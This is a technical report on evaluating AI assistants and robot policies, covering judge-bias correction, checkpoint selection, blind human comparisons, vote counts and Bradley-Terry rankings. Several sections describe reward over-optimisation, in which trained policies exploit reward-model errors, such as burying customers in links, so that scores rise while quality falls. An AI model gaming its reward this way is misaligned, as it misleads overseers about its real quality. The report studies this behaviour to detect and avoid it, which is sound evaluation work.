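The method converts the judge's probabilities for each verdict into Z_judge, then uses a small set of human labels to estimate β and γ. Suppose the judge gives D's reply a 57% chance of beating B's (log-odds of 0.3), and D's reply has two more links. If β is 1 and each extra link adds 0.4 to the judge's score, the corrected log-odds are 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The estimated chance that people prefer D's reply falls to 38%.

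Across six judges and two benchmarks, the corrected judgments agreed better with human ratings. The correction only covers features that the engineers include, and a new checkpoint may have a habit that none of the labelled replies showed. Without any features, the correction only rescales the score, so it can't change which reply to a question comes first. When Landesberg tried a similar order-preserving calibration on the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

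### Over-optimisation

When a policy is trained against a reward model, later checkpoints can score higher even though people like their replies less. This is called over-optimisation. It happens because training favours replies with high scores, and some replies score highly only because of errors in the reward model.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point π₀. The best policy under a common form of this limit is

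π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β)

where a smaller β allows more change. Suppose 1% of the incumbent's replies bury the customer in links, and the reward model wrongly scores them 5 points above the rest, which all score the same. At β = 2, the share of such replies rises to 11%. At β = 1 it is 60%, and at β = 0.5 it is 99.6%. A test on the incumbent's replies could easily miss an error that affects 1% of them, and training would then turn it into the assistant's main behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict, before training, which robot behaviours a learned visual reward will amplify.

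In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. They measured how far each policy had moved by K, its KL divergence from the old policy. K is the average, over the new policy's replies, of the log of the new policy's probability for a reply divided by the old policy's. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of K, then levelled off or fell.

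Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the most that a policy can gain from M comparisons is

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among replies and p is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly: if p is 1%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons lifts it from 3.3σ to 3.9σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the people, so the results show how policies drift from one model's preferences when they train against smaller models.

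Newer training runs show the same divergence between score and quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions against a scoring rubric improved on a separate, harder test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600, its score on the harder test had fallen below that, although its training-style score had risen to 72%. A science model fell 22 points from its peak.

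Sahoo and Shenk's legal model got worse much sooner. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Accuracy fell even though the model's KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines under direct preference optimization, which trains without a separate reward model. It also reports that reward models that reason before answering did better on validation tests, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained policies against them.

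These experiments mostly measured quality with benchmarks, answer keys or other models, so we can only infer that human approval would fall too. The inference is reasonable when the amplified behaviour is something people dislike, such as including many useless links.

### Selecting with a different scorer

Developers should therefore not select a checkpoint with the scorer they trained it on, because training has already pushed the checkpoints towards that scorer's mistakes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, explains why a different scorer does not have to be perfect. A scorer used only for ranking needs to be accurate only on average, because nothing has searched for its errors, whereas a training reward must have no errors that the policy can find and exploit.

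New questions alone don't provide this independence. *PragReST* (2026) chose checkpoints on questions that the model had not trained on, but graded the answers with the same judge that had supplied the training reward. This can reveal that a checkpoint has memorised its training questions, but not that it has learned a habit the judge overrates on every question. The paper's final results do use separate benchmarks, where such a habit could show up.

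The choice of selection rule matters less when the reward checks something exactly. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics and compared several rules. On a test of 500 problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.4% when the checkpoint was chosen by training reward, 75.4% when it was chosen by reward on held-out questions, and 75.1% when the last checkpoint was used. None of these three rules was consistently best across the other models and tests.

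A different model may still share the training scorer's faults. When all three of Han and Kim's low-cost judges picked a winner, they all disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Unusual votes by individual users probably explain part of the excess. Three of the five judges also favoured systems from their own company more than human voters did. A good selection judge would therefore come from a different company than both the training scorer and the candidates, and engineers would still have to check it against human votes.

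A judge that starts out independent of training can also lose that independence. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a racing game, and the researchers trained an agent on each. A second model compared videos of every pair of agents to judge which drove better, and a Bradley-Terry fit to its verdicts determined the winner. The judge had no influence on training in the first round, but its verdicts then helped decide which reward functions to try next, so the later agents came from a search it had guided. Finishing positions in races provided a measure from outside that search.

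The billing company could plot the training reward and an independent judge's win rate for all 30 checkpoints. If the reward keeps rising after the win rate starts to fall, the company should use its human votes on the checkpoints around the win rate's peak. It shouldn't quote the peak as the expected win rate, since the highest of 30 noisy scores is usually too high.

### Testing a reward model by how it orders policies

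A reward model's usual test is whether it prefers the right output in each pair. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, test whether it puts whole policies in the right order. Their difficulty was to find policies whose correct order they knew without knowing the true reward, so they built them from pairs of preferred and rejected episodes:

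1. From the preferred episodes, they estimate how valuable each action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
2. They train a first policy to imitate the rejected episodes.
3. They repeatedly increase the probability of the actions with high estimated value. If the estimates are exact, each new policy is better than the last.
4. They run all the policies from the same starting situations, add up the rewards that the tested model gives them, and compare the resulting order with the known one.

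The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC, is the average Spearman correlation between the two orders. The researchers tried it on a grid game, in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated running robot. They compared it with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which checks agreement on pairs of episodes:

| Reward tested | Pair agreement, both tasks | PPAC, grid game | PPAC, running robot |
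|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Plus a small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Plus a large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid game) or random (robot) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The pair test could not distinguish the true reward from one with a large distracting bonus, because the preferred and rejected episodes differed so much that even the distorted reward ordered them correctly. The intermediate policies in PPAC differ less, so the distortion changes their order.

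The evidence is still thin. The "preferences" came from trained agents, with the better agent's episodes always preferred, and real people are less consistent. The method also assumes that the preferred episodes come from an optimal policy, which is seldom true of the chatbot replies people prefer. Wang and colleagues caution that a high PPAC is only meaningful for the kinds of behaviour in the data. This makes it a weak defence against over-optimisation, because a reward model that overvalues links can still get a perfect score if none of the test policies sends customers too many of them.

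### Choosing robot checkpoints without new trials

Robot developers have a stronger reason to avoid testing every checkpoint, because each trial takes time on a real machine and may break something. A common shortcut is to show a checkpoint recordings of successful attempts and measure how much its predicted actions differ from the recorded ones. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) argue in *RACE* that the average difference is misleading, because many small deviations may be harmless while a single large one can make the robot drop a cup. After that, the rest of the recording no longer matches the situation the robot would face.

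RACE first works out how much variation is normal. For each moment, it finds similar moments in the successful recordings and sets a threshold η from the differences between the actions taken there. If a checkpoint's action differs from the recorded one by δ, and there is only one type of movement to consider, the score for that step is

pₜ = e^−max(δ/η − 1, 0)

Deviations within the threshold cost nothing. RACE then multiplies each step's score by all the earlier ones and averages these running products:

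score = (1/T) Σₜ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

In a hypothetical ten-step task, one checkpoint deviates by 3 thresholds on step 3 and by 0.2 on each of the other nine steps, while another deviates by 1.05 thresholds on every step. The first has the smaller average deviation, 0.48 against 1.05, but its RACE score is 0.31 and the other's is 0.77. If the large deviation came on step 9 instead, the first checkpoint would score 0.83 and rank higher. That ranking would be a mistake if dropping the cup near the end ruins the task as surely as dropping it early.

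In simulation, the researchers trained robots on eight tasks, ten times each, and measured the success of 12 checkpoints per run with 200 trials each. With ten held-out expert demonstrations as the recordings, the results were:

| Method | Rank correlation with success | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best checkpoint in top five | Regret, as share of best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 95% | 8% |
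| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 75% | 24% |
| Mean squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The comparison with validation loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for validation loss's correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.93. RACE's advantage was clearer when the recordings came from another policy's successful attempts, with a correlation of 0.79 for RACE and −0.10 for validation loss. The researchers also ran 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, covering six tasks with ten checkpoints each. RACE's rankings again followed success more closely than the alternatives did. But with 30 trials per checkpoint, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true order of checkpoints with similar success rates is unclear.

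RACE also needs some tuning. Across the simulated tasks and sources of recordings, its average correlation was 0.80 with settings chosen for each task and 0.69 with shared settings. It predicts whether the robot will finish the task, but people may prefer a slower robot that doesn't swing a pan near their heads. Kim and colleagues recommend using it to decide which checkpoints to test in real trials. In the simulations with expert demonstrations, testing five checkpoints instead of 12 would have included the best one 95% of the time.

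## Running blind head-to-head comparisons

Once reward models and AI judges have narrowed the candidates to A and B, the billing company can afford to pay people to compare the two policies' answers head to head. It needs to set up the comparison carefully, because a flaw that favours A on every vote won't average out, even over 10,000 votes.

### Setting up the comparison

The questions should be a random sample of what customers actually ask, because rankings can depend heavily on the kind of task. *CoEval* (2026) used AI judges to rank six models in four domains. The rankings hardly agreed, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.19 between pairs of domains. The model that ranked first overall ranked first in only one domain.

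Neither the voters nor the people running the test should know which candidate wrote which answer. Removing the names may not be enough. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which an attacker could accurately identify the model behind a reply on Chatbot Arena. Engineers who have spent months on one candidate could probably recognise its phrasing too, so they shouldn't vote.

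Within a pair, both candidates need the same question, customer records, tools and length limit. The company also has to decide whether speed counts. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians ask their own medical questions and compare two language models' answers. Both answers appear as the models write them, so clinicians can see which model is faster, but they can't vote until both finish. Showing only finished answers would hide the difference in speed, which makes sense for judging the text alone, but customers will notice a ten-second wait.

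Each candidate's answer should appear on the left or right at random. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They estimated that being on the right added 0.02 to an answer's log-odds of winning, so it would win 50.5% of the time against an equally good answer. This effect is tiny, but other voters may be more biased, and randomising is easy. Sun and colleagues also included position in their Bradley-Terry model to correct for its effect. With robots, the equivalent of position is which policy goes first.

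Voters need to be able to choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". In Fradkin and colleagues' data, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad". Researchers count ties in different ways. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a ranking of robot policies, records them but fits its scores only to votes that pick a winner. Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as one win and one loss. With only two candidates, neither method changes which one is ahead. If A gets 45 votes and B gets 30, with 25 ties, A's win rate is 60% without the ties and 57.5% with them. With more candidates, the method could change the order, so the company should choose one in advance and check the result with another. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, tried 12 combinations of scoring choices, including three ways of handling ties, and got the same order every time.

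The records should keep "both are bad" votes separate from ties. A voter may have no favourite because both answers are excellent or because both are useless, and only the first is a reason to deploy either policy.

The engineers also need a rule for missing answers. ORAV doesn't count a missing video as a loss, and separately reports how often each system produced a video. For the billing company, counting a missing answer as a loss is safer, because otherwise a candidate that times out on hard questions would avoid the comparisons it was most likely to lose.

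### How many votes it takes

Suppose people who pick a winner choose A over B with probability p. The number of decisive votes needed to tell p from 50% is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly declare a winner between equal candidates one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real preference of size p four times in five. For p = 55%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0025, or about 780 votes. Ties and "both bad" votes add to the total:

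| True share for the better candidate | Decisive votes needed | All votes, if 32% pick no winner |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,200 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,150 |
| 60% | 190 | 290 |
| 71% | 42 | 62 |

Halving a candidate's lead roughly quadruples the votes needed to confirm it. At the price quoted earlier for usable crowd labels, confirming a 52% preference would cost about $6,700. That may not be worth paying, since choosing the worse of two such similar candidates loses little.

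Comparing A with B directly takes far fewer votes than comparing each with the incumbent. Under the Bradley-Terry scores from the start of the report, A beats B 60% of the time, and detecting that preference takes about 190 decisive votes. Distinguishing A's 71% win rate against the incumbent from B's 62% would take about 430 votes for each candidate, or 860 in all. The company still has to check that the winner beats the incumbent, but that takes only 42 more votes if A's true win rate is 71%.

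Before they start, the engineers should decide how many votes to collect. If they test for significance at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 19%.

With too few votes, a ranking may contain little but chance. MedArena lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top model for neurology because it won 8 of 13 comparisons, and a fair coin would do at least that well 29% of the time. *SlopBench* (2026), which asked people which of two texts was cleaner writing, simulated votes on 18 equally good models, with about 160 games for each. Ninety percent of the time, a model's rating fell between 1424 and 1577. Models at opposite ends of that range would appear to differ by enough for one to win 71% of the time. (Part of the spread comes from the rating method, which moves a score a long way after each vote, so more votes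 alone wouldn't remove it.)

### Votes that share a question or a judge

The formula assumes that votes are independent, which is rarely true. If A misreads one customer's invoice, nearly everyone who sees that question will prefer B, so ten votes on one question contain less information than one vote on each of ten questions. Votes from the same person are also related, because a voter who dislikes long answers will keep voting against the wordier candidate.

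A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes on each question and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same question. With 78 questions, ten votes on each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 780 votes are equivalent to about 280 independent votes. Using a new question for every vote would avoid this loss, and the billing company has plenty of questions in its logs.

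A few heavy voters can cause the same problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in its Chatbot Arena data. Votes also varied by week, perhaps because news or changes to the website affected many voters at once. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the paper's main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18, equivalent to losing about 85% of the data.

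Resampling gives an honest margin of error without a formula for each kind of overlap. ORAV computed its intervals from 2,000 artificial datasets, each made by drawing whole test cases at random with replacement. To allow for shared questions and shared voters together, the engineers can do the following:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contained, with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
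2. Draw voters in the same way.
3. Count each vote as many times as its question came up, multiplied by the number of times its voter came up.
4. Calculate A's share of the decisive votes.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If resampling draws one voter twice and one question three times, that voter's verdict on that question counts six times. This method is cautious, and the interval could be about 1.7 times too wide if the votes really were independent. When each question has only one vote, it is better to resample voters alone. No resampling method can make up for having only five voters, because it can't show how a sixth would have voted.

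### RoboArena

Robot comparisons are harder to keep fair than chatbot comparisons because someone has to put every object back before the next policy starts. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran such comparisons at seven universities, testing seven policies on one type of robot arm. Each policy tries to follow an instruction in ordinary English, such as to put a roll of tape in a drawer.

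For each of 612 comparisons, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator chose a task, arranged the scene and ran both policies, matching the starting conditions as closely as possible. They then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why. Conditions had to match only within a pair, so no laboratory had to reproduce another's lighting or furniture. Blinding was important because at least one evaluator, Karl Pertsch, had helped develop the method behind several of the policies.

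The researchers checked the votes against what they call an "oracle" ranking, which orders the policies by average progress score. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, which brought the total to 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts. The researchers also tried a conventional evaluation, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy.

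| Method | Correlation with oracle | Average worst ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional evaluation | 0.69 | 13% |
| Votes, Elo ratings | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Votes, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Votes, task-aware scoring | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Progress scores from the same pairs | 0.98 | 1.1% |

(Elo is a rating system from chess that updates after each result. To find the ranking error, the researchers take each policy, find the largest gap in true performance between it and any policy on the wrong side of it in the ranking, and average those gaps.)

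About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the oracle isn't fully independent of the votes, because it uses the same evaluators and tasks, and 1,224 of its 4,284 attempts come from the voted pairs. The conventional evaluation didn't overlap with the oracle in this way, so the table probably exaggerates how much worse it did. The result still shows that running two policies on each task can recover almost the same order as running all seven, with less than a third of the attempts.

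The oracle is also built from progress scores, which differed from preferences in 11% of comparisons, sometimes because the evaluator gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one. In one such case, both robots finished the task, but one had dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. A ranking by progress scores was bound to match this oracle well, so its small lead over the votes doesn't show that it better reflects what people want.

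The task-aware method allows for the evaluators' choice of tasks. It sorts comparisons into groups t and sets

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The two factors after νₜ are the chance that A succeeds at the task and the chance that B fails. Each policy has an overall ability θ, and ψ is how much better or worse it does on a particular group of tasks. The difficulty of a group is τ, and ν is the group's share of all comparisons. Nobody has to label the tasks, because the method infers the groups from the votes.

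Task difficulty alone doesn't change which policy is ahead. Suppose A succeeds at an ordinary task 60% of the time and B succeeds 40% of the time. A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%, so A wins 69% of the decisive comparisons, those where exactly one policy succeeds. On a harder task, their success rates might be 10% and 4.7%. Then 14% of comparisons would be decisive, but A would still win 69% of them, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The method's prediction for that share can differ from Bradley-Terry's only through ψ, which allows a policy to be good at picking things up and bad at folding cloth.

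With the default 60 groups and seven policies, the method must estimate 420 values of ψ from only 612 votes. It pulls these values towards zero to avoid fitting noise. With so few policies, a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.97 is no reason to prefer this method to the simpler model.

*RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that the freedom to choose tasks in RoboArena makes experiments on a single factor difficult, and that RoboArena used only one type of robot. If a policy loses in a dim kitchen, the votes can't show whether the light was the reason.

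### Standards that rise over time

Chen and colleagues show why it is risky for a company that keeps testing new versions to compare this month's results with last year's. They studied 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models that hadn't changed. Each model was either a dated version that its vendor described as fixed or one with published weights.

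Voters became steadily harsher about the same pairs:

| Verdict on the same pair | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month, which is large compared with its average of 17.1%. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet over seven months of 2024, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start (95% interval for the change: −1.9 to +1.9 points).

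The relative verdicts were less stable in 2023. In the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level. Side-by-side votes therefore seem much more stable than absolute verdicts, though not completely stable.

The voters seem to have changed. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Harder questions don't seem to explain much of this, since adjusting for language, subject and difficulty only reduced the main trend to 1.63 points. But the records don't include the questions, so the adjustment may have missed something. They also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

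Voters' expectations seem to have risen as models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. But "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

The billing company should therefore compare candidates side by side in the same weeks, and include an unchanged reference model in every round. Suppose customers found 80% of B's answers acceptable in January and 76% of a new candidate's answers acceptable in July. Over the same months, the incumbent's score fell from 70% to 60%, although the model hadn't changed. B was 10 points ahead of the incumbent and the new candidate is 16 points ahead, so the new candidate is probably better despite its lower score.

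Chen and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 18 frozen models. For each model, they used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on its own pairs. The average rise in "both are bad" verdicts fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to be getting worse.

The reference has to stay the same in every respect, including its system prompt and length limit. If the company calls a vendor's model by an undated name, the model may change without notice. Stored answers to a fixed set of questions are a stricter reference, because the questions can't change either. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters to pick the better answer and, separately, to say whether each one is acceptable. The company could then use the picks to rank the candidates and the acceptability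 ratings to decide whether any is good enough.

### Crowds and experts

Different groups of judges can produce different rankings, and the classic evidence comes from machine translation. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and unlike the crowd, the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The translators also used a more detailed marking scheme, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

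No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this test by having a crowd and a group of experts rank the same language models on the same questions. Huang and colleagues come closest. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first:

| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
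| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to change which model ranked first, because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were nearly tied. In each removed vote, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

MT-bench is more likely to be more robust because of a wider gap between its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, than because of its expert voters. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the 80 carefully designed questions explain its robustness, but MT-bench was almost as hard to overturn with an AI judge, so the experts can't be the main reason.

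Crowds can also score answers differently from experts without changing the ranking, for example by being equally generous to every system. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of supportive conversations. But their ratings also agreed poorly with the experts' from one conversation to the next, so some systems might benefit more than others, which could change the ranking.

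Hiring people who call themselves experts may not help. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers who claimed expertise in English labelled 68.5% of examples correctly, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with training in the subject got 80.8%. Giving potential judges a short test with known answers would be better than asking about their background.

Real experts don't judge on accuracy alone either. MedArena collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who took a median of 55 seconds over each. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the leading model dropped to third place, though the scores at the top were close. (Whether voters notice wrong answers is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

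Voters also differ in their tastes. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes to estimate how much tastes vary, then simulated users choosing among ten models. For 53% of them, the best model was not the one that was best for the average user. However, users' own best models won only 55% of comparisons with the overall favourite. Many users' favourites were evidently not much better for them than the overall favourite, which weakens the case against a single ranking. The researchers estimated tastes for the whole population without following individual voters, so some of the variation may come from people wanting different things at different times.

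The billing company should recruit voters from its own customers, roughly in proportion to how much they use the assistant. It should also have accountants vote on some of the same pairs, without seeing the customers' choices. If A beats B by 60% to 40% among accountants, about 190 decisive votes would usually be enough to show it. If the accountants clearly prefer B, the company will have to decide whose judgment the ranking should follow.

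## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

With two candidates, the votes are already a ranking. With three or more, the company has a separate result for every pair and has to combine them into one order. Suppose it has collected 200 decisive votes on each pairing of A, B and the incumbent:

| Pair | Votes | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against incumbent | 142–58 | 71% | 69.4% |
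| B against incumbent | 124–76 | 62% | 63.6% |
| A against B | 110–90 | 55% | 56.5% |

### Fitting the scores

The last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model. The engineers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If people preferred policy i to policy j in wᵢⱼ votes, the best scores β maximise

L(β) = Σ wᵢⱼ × log[ 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)) ]

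where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a simple condition: each policy's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. A won 252 of its 400 comparisons, B won 214 and the incumbent won 134. The software starts with equal scores, which predict 200 wins for everyone, then raises A's and B's scores relative to the incumbent's until the totals match. With the incumbent fixed at 0, it stops at 0.82 for A and 0.56 for B.

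The fitted win rates differ slightly from the observed ones because no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Scores that matched A's odds against B (1.22) and B's odds against the incumbent (1.63) would give A odds of 1.22 × 1.63 = 1.99 against the incumbent, but the observed odds are 2.45. With 200 votes per pair, chance easily produces a mismatch of this size.

The engineers can calculate intervals for the scores with a formula based on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. They can also resample the votes, refit the scores each time and take the middle 95% of the results. If voters or questions recur, they should resample those instead of individual votes, as described earlier. When the votes are independent, both methods give about 0.58 to 1.06 for A and 0.32 to 0.79 for B.

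These intervals overlap, but A is still significantly ahead because the interval for the difference between the two scores, 0.03 to 0.50, excludes zero. Both scores are measured from the incumbent, so chance error in the incumbent's votes shifts both in the same direction and cancels in the difference. The interval for the difference is therefore the right one to use when choosing between A and B. Chatbot Arena has used a cruder rule, described by Huang and colleagues, in which a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. By that rule, A and B would tie for first place.

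The 200 direct votes alone are too few to show whether people prefer A or B, since a 110–90 split is compatible with a true win rate from 48% to 62%. The model's estimate is more precise because it also uses the 400 votes comparing policies with the incumbent. That extra precision is justified only if one score per policy accurately describes how people vote.

### Near-copies are easier to tell apart

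Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the one-score assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024 on 129 models. They added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (βᵢ − βⱼ)

They set k to 1 for models from different companies and estimated it for related models. If one score per model were enough, every k would be 1. They then repeated the test on a smaller set of votes from 2025:

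| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

People preferred the large version of Meta's Llama 3 (70B) to the small one (8B) in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. Based on how the two did against the same other models, the predicted figure was 60.3%. Multiplying the log-odds of a predicted win by 1.37 raises a win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

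Economists have known of this pattern since 1960, when Gerard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. People choosing between a symphony and a string quartet mostly follow their taste, but when choosing between two recordings of the symphony they can only go by the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably. Similarly, a vote between a brief answer and a detailed one from unrelated models depends partly on whether the voter likes detail. If two versions of one model both write detailed answers, that taste favors neither, and the vote depends on the remaining differences, such as a wrong date in one answer.

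Bakshi and colleagues put this into a formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the random parts of voters' reactions to two related models, and ρ₀ the same correlation for unrelated models. Then, approximately,

k = √[ (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) ]

If reactions to unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47.

The evidence for this explanation is decent but indirect. Pairs of models with more similar wording had more decisive votes in the 2025 data and in an overlapping set of 2024 votes with available answers. Similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well. Release timing doesn't seem to be the cause, because unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. But it's also possible that voters differ in how much they like some feature that related models share, and the votes can't rule this out.

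The multiplier for versions of one model also depends on how ties are counted. Voters declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the multiplier falls from 1.37 to 1.19.

This makes little difference to the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. The largest change in any model's score would shift an even match to about 51 to 49. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the order.

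It matters more to a developer who reads a predicted win rate off the scores. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a new version that is either compared with its predecessor directly or compared only with unrelated models. The typical errors in its estimated win rate over the predecessor, in percentage points, were:

| Votes | Compared with predecessor | Compared with unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
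| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

More votes against other models can't bring the error below about 2.5 points, because even precisely measured scores put the two versions too close together. The simulation assumes the estimated multipliers are true, so it illustrates how much error the effect would cause but doesn't independently confirm the effect. In principle, the developer could apply the multiplier to the scores, but when Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers from older votes to newer models, the improvement in predicting winners was too uncertain to establish. It is safer to compare a new version directly with its predecessor.

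The billing company has done this, but its fitted scores have a related problem. B, unlike A, is a near-copy of the incumbent. If people tell B from the incumbent more sharply than the scores allow for, B's 124–76 result exaggerates its lead over the incumbent, and the fit places B too close to A. Refitting the 600 votes with a multiplier of 1.37 for that pair raises A's predicted win rate over B from 56.5% to 58%. The change is small, but it is another reason to check the direct votes between the leading candidates before trusting the scores.

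### When a handful of votes decides the leader

Huang and colleagues found the two votes, mentioned earlier, that decided first place on Chatbot Arena by estimating how much the removal of each vote would narrow the gap between two models. They then deleted the most influential ones and refitted the scores to confirm that the order changed. They did the same for ranks based on overlapping intervals, where the question is whether the set of models sharing first place changes:

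| Website | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |

These figures are less alarming than they look. When two models are nearly tied, removing the votes that most favor the leader will reverse their order, and Huang and colleagues found that the order of two models was more fragile when their scores were closer. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, Chatbot Arena kept the same leader in 77 of 100 trials, and every other dataset kept its leader in all 100.

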